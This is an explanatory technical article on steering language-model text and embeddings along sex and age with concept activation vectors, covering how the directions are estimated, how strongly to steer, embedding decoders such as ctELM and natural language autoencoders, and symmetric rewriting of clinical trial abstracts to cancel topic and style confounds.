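# Steering language-model text along sex and age with concept activation vectors

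## What a concept vector is and how it moves text

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction, in the space of numbers a neural network computes with, along which a trait such as sex or age varies. Researchers estimate it from labelled examples, such as texts about women and texts about men. They can then add the vector to the numbers that represent a new text and have a language model write from the result. This is called steering. If it works, the new version describes someone of the other sex or of another age and is otherwise the same. Researchers have tried steering on abstracts of clinical trials, short biographies, a chatbot's internal representation of its user and descriptions of patients, and auditors have used it to look for bias. The arithmetic is only one multiplication and one addition, so most of the difficulty is in finding the right direction and checking what else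 changed along with the trait.

### Texts as points

An embedding is a list of numbers, always of the same length, that represents a whole piece of text. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A few hundred or a few thousand fix a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the same geometry holds there. A good embedding model puts texts with similar meanings close together, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

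cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The similarity is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (2, 1) and (2, 0) it is about 0.89. Length doesn't affect it, so (2, 1) and (200, 100) have a similarity of 1.

Language models hold lists of numbers too, and many more of them. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting the next token again and again. Between input and prediction sit the layers, a few dozen processing steps that run one after another. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, write the whole model as a chain:

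x₀ = E(s), xₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ₊₁(xₜ), y = U(x_T)

E turns the prompt s into lists of numbers, each ℓ is a layer, and U turns the last list into a prediction. A hidden state is the list the model holds for one token at one layer, typically several thousand numbers long. Each layer adds its result to a running total, so a vector added after layer 14 goes into layer 15 and affects everything computed after that.

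A text has one embedding, which is a single list of numbers, but it has a hidden state for every token at every layer. Steering hidden states therefore also requires choosing which layers and tokens to change.

### From word pairs to concept vectors

The idea of representing a human trait as a direction is older than today's language models. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied word embeddings that a program had learned from Google News articles, with each word represented by 300 numbers. In such embeddings, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so subtraction can solve analogy puzzles. The same subtraction also paired "computer programmer" with "homemaker".

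They then looked for one gender direction. Differences such as she − he and mother − father were not all parallel, partly because words have several uses ("man the station") and partly because each pair has its own associations. So the team took ten pairs and extracted the direction that accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. This direction accounted for much more of the variation than any other.

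The direction between "she" and "he" captured gender stereotypes almost as well as it captured gender by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that are gendered only by stereotype, such as "sewing". Sorting the words by whether they lay closer to "she" or to "he" was correct for 92% of the first kind and 89% of the second. Moving a text along such a direction will therefore probably change both its definitional and its stereotypical gender associations.

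Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the term "concept activation vector" (CAV) for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To get a vector for "striped", they collected photos of striped things and a set of random photos, ran both through the network, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by the numbers at one layer. The CAV is the direction at right angles to that classifier's boundary. They used it to measure whether a concept affects the network's classifications. If a tiny step along "striped" raises the network's score for "zebra" in most zebra photos, then stripes matter to how the network recognises zebras.

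Kim and colleagues also warned that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV. This applies to every later use of the method, because the procedure returns a direction whether or not there is a concept to find. To guard against this, they trained the vector repeatedly against different random examples, typically 500 times, and discarded any concept whose results were inconsistent.

### Two estimates that can disagree

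Suppose a researcher has the embeddings or hidden states of two groups of texts, group 1 with the trait and group 2 without it. There are two common ways to get a direction from these vectors.

One is Kim's. A linear classifier gives each point h a score w · h + b and assigns it to group 1 if the score is positive. The weights w stand at right angles to the boundary, and dividing by their length gives a vector of length one:

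v = w / ‖w‖

The vector w can come from logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability, or from a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary where it leaves the widest gap between the groups.

The other way needs no training at all. Average each group and subtract:

v = m₁ − m₂

This is the mean-difference vector. It measures something different, rather than the same thing more crudely, as a two-dimensional example can show.

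Let the group averages differ by (2, 1). Within each group let both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, so that points with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one. The best linear classifier for such data (for bell-shaped groups, the best of any kind) multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix Σ:

Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₂) = (4/3) × (2 − 0.5, −1 + 1) = (2, 0)

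The second coordinate gets no weight, although the groups differ by 1 there. With a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 2 in the first coordinate already predicts that difference, so once the first coordinate is known, the second adds no information about group membership.

The best direction for telling the groups apart is (2, 0), but only by a small margin. With bell-shaped groups of equal size, it sorts 84.1% of points correctly, compared with 82.8% for (2, 1). Adding (2, 0) to the average member of group 2 gives it the same classifier score as the average member of group 1, but leaves its second coordinate unchanged. The resulting point is 1.15 standard deviations from the average position of group 1 members with the same first coordinate. Adding (2, 1) instead moves the average member of group 2 exactly to the centre of group 1.

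Researchers studying brain recordings had been treating large classifier weights as a sign of where in the brain something happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this can mislead, and they distinguished filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern describes how the signal shows up in the data. In their simplest example, sensor 1 records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and sensor 2 records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), since subtracting sensor 2 cancels the heartbeat, so half of the weight falls on a sensor with no brain signal. The pattern is (1, 0), since the brain signal appears only in sensor 1.

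Adding the filter to the recording, as if it were the pattern, raises the apparent brain signal by 2 and lowers the apparent heartbeat by 1. The change in heartbeat is off-target, even though the classifier is perfect.

For linear models, the repair is to multiply the filter by the covariance of the data. In the two-dimensional example, Σ times (2, 0) recovers the mean difference, (2, 1).

This matters in real image classifiers. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) planted known concepts in pictures, such as a printed timestamp on photos of skin lesions. They could then run the same picture with and without the concept to see how the network's activations changed. Mean differences pointed closer to the true direction than classifier normals did, at every layer tested and on all three datasets, even though classifier normals better separated the pictures with the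 concept from those without it.

For language models the best evidence comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They built a continuous family of directions,

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where I is the identity matrix and λ works as a dial. Small values give something close to the best classifier, and very large values give the mean difference. In three open models they measured how well each direction detected a concept and how strongly it steered. To keep the comparison fair, they set the strengths so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

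The best detectors were towards the classifier end. They scored a random example with the concept above a random example without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. The best steering directions were always closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, a near-best detector moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference. A direction between the two steered better than either, but its advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for detecting and for steering matched.

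So the mean difference looks like the better default for changing a trait, though the evidence comes from two concepts, neither of which is sex or age. The two directions can also differ less in practice than in the clean example, because most classifiers are trained with a penalty on large weights. When the groups are equal in size, a heavy penalty turns the classifier normal towards the mean difference. Two papers that both report a "classifier normal" may therefore use rather different directions if their penalties differ.

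The mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the groups. If the trials in women are more often about breast cancer, m₁ − m₂ points partly towards breast cancer, and a classifier will rely on the same difference. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) state in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that the mean difference estimates the direction of the concept when the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. That control has to come from the data, for example through symmetric augmentation, in which researchers rewrite every example of each group into the other group so that both cover the same topics.

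### How far to move

With a direction in hand, the simplest rule is to add the same multiple of it every time:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative value moves the text in the opposite direction. If the concept vector is the raw difference between the two group averages, α = 1 is a step as long as the gap between them. If the vector is scaled to length one, α is the length of the step, and whether that step is large depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker report an average within-group variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in Meta's LLaMA model and of 4,000 to 7,000 in Google's Gemma. A strength of 5 would therefore be very large in LLaMA and negligible in Gemma, so raw values of α from different studies are not comparable.

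Increasing the steering strength α helps only up to a point. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed the fixed rule with mean-difference vectors in a simplified language model where each concept is a set of tokens. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, which leaves a useful range of strengths where the concept is favoured and the text is still varied. Beyond that range, the probability concentrates on a few tokens. The peak also shifts with context, so no single α is ideal for every text. Experiments on eleven real models supported the theory.

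The change can also be abrupt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models steering as a shift in the log-odds of a behaviour, proportional to α. The probability of the behaviour therefore follows an S-shaped curve as α changes, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. This model of steering closely predicted the behaviour of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at strengths left out of the fitting. Near the steep part, a small increase in α flips the output, so a result at one strength may be a poor guide to the result at a nearby strength.

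A fixed α also treats every text alike, including texts that already have the trait. The alternative is to compute α for each input, so that the classifier gives a probability chosen in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, do this in a method they call GCAV. The derivation takes a few lines. A logistic classifier gives a hidden state h the probability

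P(h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Move h along v = w/‖w‖. Since w · v = ‖w‖, the score rises by α‖w‖:

P(h + αv) = σ(w · h + b + α‖w‖)

Set this equal to the wanted probability p and undo σ, whose inverse is the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)):

w · h + b + α‖w‖ = ln(p / (1 − p))

α = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − b − w · h] / ‖w‖

If the goal is a probability of at least p and the text already meets it, α is zero. Otherwise, α is the smallest step along v that reaches the goal, because σ is an increasing function. For example, if ‖w‖ = 2 and p = 0.9 (log-odds of 2.20), a text with a score of −3, which the classifier rates at 5%, needs α = 2.60. A text with a score of 1, rated at 73%, needs α = 0.60.

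Zhang and colleagues tested the rule mainly on toxic language. On 1,000 highly toxic prompts, the better version of GCAV cut the average toxicity score of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.18 to 0.09. An older method with a fixed strength cut it to 0.16. The older method also finds its direction from pairs of prompts, without a classifier, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain comes from the per-input strength.

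Other rules have different goals. Cheng and Amo Alonso look for the smallest shift, in any direction, that brings the classifier's output into an allowed range. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead uses the largest α that keeps the shifted state plausible for the target group, which guards against producing states that no real text would have.

All these rules also work with a mean-difference vector. Replacing ‖w‖ in the last formula with w · (m₁ − m₂) gives the multiple of m₁ − m₂ needed to reach probability p. The averages then set the direction of the shift, and the classifier sets its size. But a rule that uses a classifier's probability guarantees only that probability. In the two-dimensional example, the shift along (2, 0) would reach the target probability even though it leaves the second coordinate unchanged. Cheng and Amo Alonso note that their guarantee holds for the hidden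 states, and that extending it to the written text takes further, rigid assumptions.

### The linearity assumption

Everything so far assumes that a trait corresponds to one straight direction, the same for every text, and that moving along it changes only that trait. The first assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. A good deal of evidence supports it, including that steering often works, but nobody has shown that it holds for every trait. Fel and colleagues note that recent work has found concepts whose representation is curved or takes up several dimensions. A linear classifier can still detect such a concept easily, even when changing it properly requires a curved path.

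The risk that a straight line misrepresents the concept is more obvious for age than for sex. Two averages define a straight line regardless of what lies between them. If texts about children, adults and old people lie along an arc, the line from children to old people cuts inside the arc, and its midpoint may not describe a 45-year-old. Data on sex usually come in two groups, so the midpoint is seldom tested.

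We can check whether the assumption is good enough in each case by asking whether the target trait changed and whether anything else changed with it.

The classifier that supplied the vector cannot be used to judge whether steering worked, because the shift was designed to change that classifier's score. A person or another system has to examine the written text and check for the right trait. Zhang and colleagues made a vector for "child" from prompts on that topic. When they steered with it and asked the model to introduce a building, it described a children's museum. This is successful topic control, but the vector would be useless for changing a patient's age, because it reflects the examples used to make it, regardless of its label.

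Zhang and colleagues give a small example of how to answer the second question. They steered text along sports, formality and sentiment at once and raised only the sports strength. With GCAV, sports content increased, while formality and positive sentiment rose only slightly. With the older fixed-strength method, sports content hardly changed, and formality and sentiment fluctuated when they should have stayed level. A test that measured only sports content would have missed those fluctuations.

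Sex and age are harder to handle than a concept with only two traits, because it is less clear which traits belong to them. The goal is a counterfactual text, in which one attribute changes and everything that does not depend on it stays the same. If a trial's participants change from men to women, the drug and the dose should stay the same, but a rule that excludes pregnant participants may reasonably appear. A reference to prostate cancer would have to be replaced, and no formula for α can determine what should replace it.

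## Language models that turn embeddings back into text

Adding a concept vector to a text's embedding gives another list of numbers, which nobody can read. When hidden states are steered instead, the language model computes its next words from the changed numbers. An embedding model only converts text to numbers, so turning a changed embedding back into text requires a separate method.

A decoder is a model that writes text from an embedding, even when no existing text has that embedding. Suppose a researcher takes the embedding of an abstract about a knee-exercise trial in men and moves it towards women. The researcher needs a decoder to turn the new embedding into text. Looking up the nearest real abstract would find a different trial, unless somebody has run the same trial in women. Pasting the embedding into a chatbot doesn't work either, because an ordinary language model hasn't been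 trained to interpret those numbers.

Early decoders came from privacy research on whether an attacker who obtained embeddings could recover the private texts behind them. The standard one is Vec2Text, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a two-model process. The first model guesses the text, and the second repeatedly compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and rewrites the guess to bring the two closer. The method recovers short passages accurately, but its published versions were trained on passages of at most 128 tokens and do poorly on longer ones.

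### How an embedding language model works

An embedding language model (ELM) is a language model trained to accept an embedding in its prompt and write about what the embedding represents. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues introduced the idea at Google Research in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (2023). A language model's layers receive only lists of numbers, so a list that doesn't come from a word can take a token's place if it has the right length and the layers can use it.

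A small network called an adapter converts the embedding z into such a list:

A(z) = W₁ σ(W₀z + b₀) + b₁

The matrices W₀ and W₁ and the lists b₀ and b₁ are learned, and σ is a simple non-linear function, which in Ondov's model replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer of the adapter turns 1,024 numbers into 2,048, and the second turns those into 4,096, the length of the list that represents a token in the language model. The adapter has about 10.5 million learned numbers, compared with 8 billion in the language model. The prompt can then be "Provide the text of the abstract", followed by the converted embedding in place of a single token.

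At first the adapter's output is meaningless to the language model. Training consists of tasks about the embedded item, each with a target answer o made up of tokens o₁, o₂ and so on. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(oₜ | prompt, A(z), o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

which is small when the model gives each correct next token a high probability. The prompt doesn't name the item, so the embedding is the model's only source of information about it beyond the part of the answer already written. To predict the name of a drug in a trial, for example, the model has to learn to extract it from z.

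Tennenholtz and colleagues trained the adapter alone first, then the adapter and language model together, and found these two stages essential. Ondov and colleagues later got nearly the same accuracy from one stage in half the time.

### Moving films and their viewers

The first ELM used MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million ratings that about 162,000 people gave to 62,000 films. Tennenholtz and colleagues made an embedding of each film from plot descriptions and reviews. They then gave a larger Google model each film's title and had it write the target answers for 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review, making the film funnier and comparing two films. The ELM received the same prompts with the title replaced by the embedding.

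To score the answers, they introduced semantic consistency, the cosine similarity between the embedding of the generated text and the embedding it is compared with. For a text o written from an embedding w,

SC(o, w) = cos(P(o), w)

where P(o) is the embedding of o. No original text is needed, so the measure also works for hypothetical films. On films left out of training, 21 of the 24 tasks scored at least 0.86.

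Semantic consistency scores did not always match human ratings. When the ELM listed similarities between two films, semantic consistency was 0.86, but human raters gave the lists only 0.37 out of 1 for agreement with the plots. When it described what a film had in common with a close neighbour, semantic consistency was 0.77, the lowest of all the tasks, but the raters gave it 0.91.

Semantic consistency also can't detect that a vector is wrong. When someone has moved the embedding, w is the moved embedding, so the measure only checks whether the decoder followed the vector. If a vector meant to change men into women also points partly towards breast cancer, a decoder that writes about breast cancer will still score well.

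For steering, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained CAVs on tags that viewers gave films, such as "funny" and "terrifying". Semantic consistency generally fell as they moved a film's embedding further along these vectors. They expected this, because an embedding moved far enough no longer resembles anything in the training data.

Each viewer's embedding u came only from ratings, and was built so that its dot product with a film's embedding m predicts the viewer's rating of that film. A second ELM turned u into a written profile of the viewer's tastes. To test a profile, the researchers had another system rank films using only the text, then compared its ranking with the ratings predicted from u. They called the agreement behavioural consistency. Surprisingly, it increased when they moved u along a CAV.

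Their explanation is that the users' preferences became more extreme. A user pushed far towards funny films ends up caring about little else, and such a user is easy to predict. The dot product shows why. After a move of αv, the predicted rating is

(u + αv) · m = u · m + α(v · m)

The first term is the user's own taste, and the second is the same for every user and grows with α. Suppose the first term is 4 for a war drama and 3 for a comedy, while v · m is 0 for the drama and 1 for the comedy. The drama leads at α = 0, the two tie at α = 1, and the comedy leads 6 to 4 at α = 3. With a large enough α, every user has nearly the same ranking, so "loves funny films" is an almost perfect profile for any of them.

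By then the user's other tastes hardly affect the ranking. Behavioural consistency doesn't measure this large off-target change, because it compares the profile with the moved user, not the original one. The change can even raise the score, since a user with only one taste is easier to describe.

### Decoding clinical trials

In January 2026, Ondov and colleagues at Yale released ctELM, the first open-source ELM. They built it to decode clinical trial abstracts from their embeddings, and later used it to move trials along sex and age vectors. It combines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with an embedding model called bge-large, which represents each abstract as 1,024 numbers. They trained it on 190,654 abstracts of randomised trials.

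The model learned five tasks: writing out the whole abstract, writing one section of it, summarising it in plain language, listing five things two abstracts have in common, and listing five differences between them. The answers for the first two tasks came from the abstracts, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote those for the other three.

The researchers then had ctELM and Vec2Text reconstruct abstracts that were not in the training set:

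| Decoder | Semantic consistency with the original abstract |
|---|---|
| Vec2Text as published | 0.70 |
| Vec2Text trained further on whole trial abstracts | 0.77 |
| Vec2Text working section by section | 0.82 |
| ctELM, 190,000 training examples | 0.83–0.86 |
| ctELM, 1.2 million training examples | 0.86–0.87 |

The average abstract is 304 tokens long, well over Vec2Text's usual limit, so the team also let it work on one section at a time. This gave Vec2Text an advantage because it received a separate embedding for each section, while ctELM had one for the entire abstract. But Vec2Text is also built on a smaller language model. When Ondov and colleagues replaced ctELM's Llama model with general-purpose Gemma models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, its score fell to 0.76 and 0.79, below the best Vec2Text result. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of ctELM's lead comes from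 the ELM method.

For their later experiments they chose a version that scored 0.86. They first tested whether it could describe believable trials from embeddings that belong to no real abstract. They averaged the embeddings of random pairs of abstracts, decoded the results, and showed each generated abstract next to a real one. Two medically trained members of the team tried to pick the real one. The two chose wrongly in 44% of 50 pairs, where random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. With abstracts from Vec2Text, they chose wrongly in only 2% of pairs, even though Vec2Text was given the easier task of decoding unmodified embeddings.

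With only fifty pairs, the true rate for ctELM could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%. A language model acting as judge gave a similar result, 40%. So the evidence that ctELM writes plausible abstracts is fairly good. But this test couldn't show whether ctELM describes the right trial, because an averaged embedding has no original abstract to compare with.

ctELM did much worse at reproducing the content of the original abstracts than at writing fluently. A language model, told to check the medical condition, study design, treatment and population, scored from 0 to 1 whether each reconstructed abstract described the same trial as the original. ctELM scored 0.34 and the best Vec2Text version scored 0.26. Their fluency scores were 0.92 and 0.29, respectively.

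Ondov and colleagues read 25 of ctELM's reconstructions from unsteered embeddings and found that it often replaced a drug with a close relative. Tropisetron became granisetron, which treats nausea in the same way, and the antibiotic telithromycin became clarithromycin. ctELM also got patient numbers wrong, giving 1,000 for a trial with 463 patients and 50 for one with 152. In another case, it omitted one of a trial's three groups.

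These are serious errors in a description of a trial, yet they barely affect semantic consistency. The version of ctELM that scored 0.34 for describing the same trial scored 0.86 for semantic consistency. Two abstracts about related anti-nausea drugs have similar meanings, so a good embedding model places them close together, and the number of patients probably has little influence on an abstract's embedding.

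Some of the detail may already be missing from the embedding, which has to fit a whole abstract into 1,024 numbers, and the rest is lost in decoding. Decoding accounts for at least part of the loss, because the Gemma models received the same embeddings as Llama and reconstructed the abstracts less well.

Anyone who steers a trial abstract with ctELM therefore needs a baseline, and text decoded from the same embedding before the move is a fairer one than the original abstract. If tropisetron in the original becomes granisetron in the steered version, the sex vector may not be the cause. The baseline also needs to be decoded more than once, because ctELM's word choice is partly random and two texts decoded from the same unmoved embedding can differ.

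### Putting hidden states into words

Researchers have also built decoders for hidden states, starting well before ctELM. A decoder can show what a hidden state contains before the model has written anything, though a model can continue writing after steering without one.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the most prominent kind, the natural language autoencoder, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h in place of a token, much as an ELM receives an embedding, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts h from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between h and the reconstruction ĥ.

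Training doesn't require correct descriptions of hidden states, which nobody knows. The researchers first train both models on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the descriptions could become gibberish that the reconstructor could still use. The trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in hidden states. Their descriptions included traits of a chatbot's user, such as gender or occupation, that the chatbot could infer from the conversation.

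Much like ctELM's abstracts, the descriptions usually get the theme right but often get the specifics wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, a 2026 paper on such errors, lists the decoder's own learned language patterns among the possible causes. A model trained on a lot of text about Korean history can produce a likely title whether or not the hidden state contains one.

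A description can identify a hidden state without describing it accurately, just as an abstract that names the wrong drug can have nearly the right embedding. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example by Chalnev, whose decoder wrote descriptions specific enough to pick out the right hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear classifiers were still better than the descriptions at identifying what those hidden states contained.

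For steering, it matters more whether a decoder's text reflects changes made to a vector. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with word analogies in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They combined hidden states, as in king − man + woman, and gave the results to verbalisers trained only on unmodified hidden states. Across four models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions contained the expected word ("queen" in this example), and almost none contained the subtracted word. The expected word still appeared in 77% to 82% of descriptions in cases where the added word ("woman") never produced it on its own.

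That is good evidence that these decoders respond to the arithmetic. However, the descriptions also mentioned the third word ("woman" in this example) 45% to 78% of the time. The test also used single words, and changing a patient from male to female in a long text while keeping everything else the same is much harder.

The reconstructor also gives a new way to make a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of a hidden state from the middle of a poem, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with the related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two outputs as the vector, and adding it changed the model's planned rhyme about half the time. In principle, editing "woman" to "man" would give a gender vector without any labelled groups, but they tested the method on a rhyme and a rule about rewards, not on gender.

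Age may be harder than gender to read from hidden states. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to recover the age group of bloggers from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Qwen usually predicted age more accurately from the verbaliser's descriptions than from the blog posts, so its hidden states held some information about age that it didn't use when asked directly. But accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suspect that the hidden states contain only limited information about age.

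They also reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a language model checked the descriptions against the text and rewarded accurate ones. The descriptions became considerably more accurate, but the verbaliser became worse at detecting concepts they had added to the hidden states with steering vectors. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

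## Building the sex and age vectors from trial abstracts

Ondov and colleagues needed one direction for sex and one for age to move a trial's embedding towards women or towards children. They built each direction from 50 published abstracts, plus rewritten versions that brought the total to 100. Each set was small enough for them to check every text by hand.

### Choosing the trials

Trials in men and trials in women are often about different conditions, so a vector made from a random sample would probably reflect the difference between topics such as pregnancy and prostate cancer. Ondov and colleagues therefore looked for trials that could have enrolled both sexes but happened to enrol only one.

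The trial abstracts came from PubMed, a public database that labels each medical paper with standard subject headings. The search for men's trials selected randomised controlled trials in English, published online in 2024, that had the heading "Male" but not "Female" and contained "men" or "boys" in the title or abstract. The search for women's trials swapped the two headings and required "women" or "girls" instead. ctELM's training abstracts came from a collection released in 2017, so it had not trained on any of these trials.

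Both searches excluded diseases and surgery of the genital and urinary organs, pelvic cancers, contraceptive devices, fertility preservation and sex hormones. The men's search also excluded hair loss. The women's search also excluded pregnancy, menopause, menstrual problems, breast cancer and osteoporosis after menopause.

Rewriting a trial of a sex-specific condition for the other sex makes no sense. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a review, gives the example of a blind swap that turns "she gave birth" into "he gave birth". *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage by language models, also avoids such swaps, leaving 22 patient descriptions without a swapped version because they involve pregnancy or sex-specific complaints, such as testicular or ovarian ones.

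For each sex, Ondov's team took the first 25 PubMed results, ranked by relevance, that passed two checks. The abstract itself had to mention the participants' sex, and it could not imply that any participants were of the other sex, as "50 adults (23 women; 46%)" does.

Next, GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, rewrote each abstract for the other sex. For a women's trial, the prompt began "Modify this abstract so the subjects are male rather than female". The set then had 100 abstracts in four equal groups: real men's trials, real women's trials, women's trials rewritten for men, and men's trials rewritten for women. The team read all 50 rewrites to check that only the sex had changed.

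The prompt didn't forbid other changes, though prompts in similar medical work do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) asked a small Llama model to swap the gender "making no other changes". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) listed the kinds of words to swap, gave an example, and asked for all other medical content to stay exactly as written. Ondov's team relied on their own reading to catch unwanted changes.

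Finally, they fitted a linear support vector machine to the 100 embeddings to get the sex vector.

The age vector came from the same procedure, with children aged 6 to 12 in one group and people aged 65 and over in the other. The searches excluded papers with headings for any other age group, which removed trials in teenagers and middle-aged adults. They also excluded twelve topics tied to childhood (including schools, growth disorders, milk teeth and child abuse) but only three tied to old age (dementia, taking many medicines at once, and activities of daily living).

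The short list for older people could have let in trials that make little sense in children. For example, it would not exclude a trial of hip fracture or cataract surgery if the abstract mentioned the participants' age, and GPT-4o would then have had to describe a hip-fracture trial in nine-year-olds. Ondov and colleagues don't list the abstracts they used, so it is unclear whether this happened.

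### What the rewriting cancels

Suppose an embedding had just three coordinates: sex, topic and machine-written style. Sex is 1 for men and −1 for women. Topic is high for sports injuries and low for bone health. Style is 0 for text by a person and higher for text by a language model. All the numbers are invented.

Say the average real men's trial is at (1, 0.6, 0) and the average real women's trial is at (−1, −0.4, 0). Excluding sex-specific diseases has not made the topics equal, because the men's trials are still more often about sports injuries. The mean difference is

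(1, 0.6, 0) − (−1, −0.4, 0) = (2, 1, 0)

Adding this to a women's trial at (−1, −0.4, 0) gives (1, 0.6, 0). The participants are now men, but the trial has also moved towards sports injuries.

To remove the difference in topic, GPT-4o rewrites the men's trial as a women's trial on the same topic. Its writing style adds 0.5 to the last coordinate, so the rewrite is at (−1, 0.6, 0.5). Subtracting this from the original leaves (2, 0, −0.5). The topic coordinate is now zero, but the vector also points away from machine-written text, because every male text in the comparison is real and every female text is a rewrite.

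The women's trials have the opposite problem. Their rewrites for men are at (1, −0.4, 0.5), and subtracting the originals gives (2, 0, 0.5). If each group contains both real and rewritten texts, the two style differences cancel:

| Texts compared | Sex | Topic | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real men's trials minus real women's trials | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Real men's trials minus their rewrites for women | 2 | 0 | −0.5 |
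| Women's trials rewritten for men minus the originals | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All male texts minus all female texts | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A support vector machine fitted to these points gives the same four directions.

The cancellation doesn't depend on the numbers. Let m and f be the average embeddings of the real men's and women's trials. Let d be the change in the embedding when the participants change from women to men, and r everything else that rewriting changes. The women's trials rewritten for men are then at f + d + r on average, and the men's trials rewritten for women are at m − d + r. The difference between the group averages is

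(m + f + d + r)/2 − (f + m − d + r)/2 = d

Both m and f drop out, so it doesn't matter how different the original trials were. The rewriting effect r also drops out if it is the same in both directions.

This design addresses real problems. For ten concepts, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared training examples in their natural mix of topics with an equally large set in which about 90% came from one topic. With the skewed set, a vector built from averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction. (In the example above, the similarity between (2, 1, 0) and the topic axis is 0.45.) The vector's steering score, which combines concept strength, relevance and fluency, fell by 46%. Subtracting the known topic direction from the vector restored the score completely.

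There is also good evidence for a style direction. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written passages with machine-written versions intended to have the same meaning. The difference between the two embeddings pointed in a similar direction across 14 datasets. Removing that direction from the embeddings reduced five search models' preference for machine-written text by 33% to 90%. The paper's most detailed results are for the search model DRAGON, not for bge-large, the model ctELM uses.

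Embeddings from the BGE family, which includes bge-large, may encode text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) examines how alike posts on political Reddit forums were from month to month. Along one group of directions in BGE embeddings, that similarity had a correlation of 0.88 with average post length on a log scale. If GPT-4o tends to lengthen or shorten abstracts, a vector built from originals and one-way rewrites could therefore also capture length. The symmetric design cancels this effect as long as both kinds of rewrite change the length equally.

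Equal change in both directions is less likely for age. When older adults become children, an abstract might gain a phrase about parents' consent, which has no counterpart in the other direction. GPT-4o was also instructed to include specific ages in every rewrite, but this should have a similar effect in both directions.

Ondov and colleagues report no comparison with vectors built from the 50 real abstracts alone. The argument for symmetry is strong, but their results don't show how much symmetry improved these two vectors.

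### When the rewriter adds stereotypes

The weak point is the condition that r must be the same in both directions. Suppose GPT-4o adds a little stereotyped content. When participants become men it moves the topic by 0.2 towards sports injuries, perhaps by describing them as athletes, and when they become women it moves the topic by 0.2 the other way. The rewrites are then at (1, −0.2, 0.5) and (−1, 0.4, 0.5), and the group averages differ by

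(1, 0.2, 0.25) − (−1, 0, 0.25) = (2, 0.2, 0)

The style still cancels, but the vector now includes 0.2 of topic. In general, if rewriting for men adds r₁ and rewriting for women adds r₂, the result is d + (r₁ − r₂)/2. Opposite changes don't cancel because they behave exactly like part of the change of sex.

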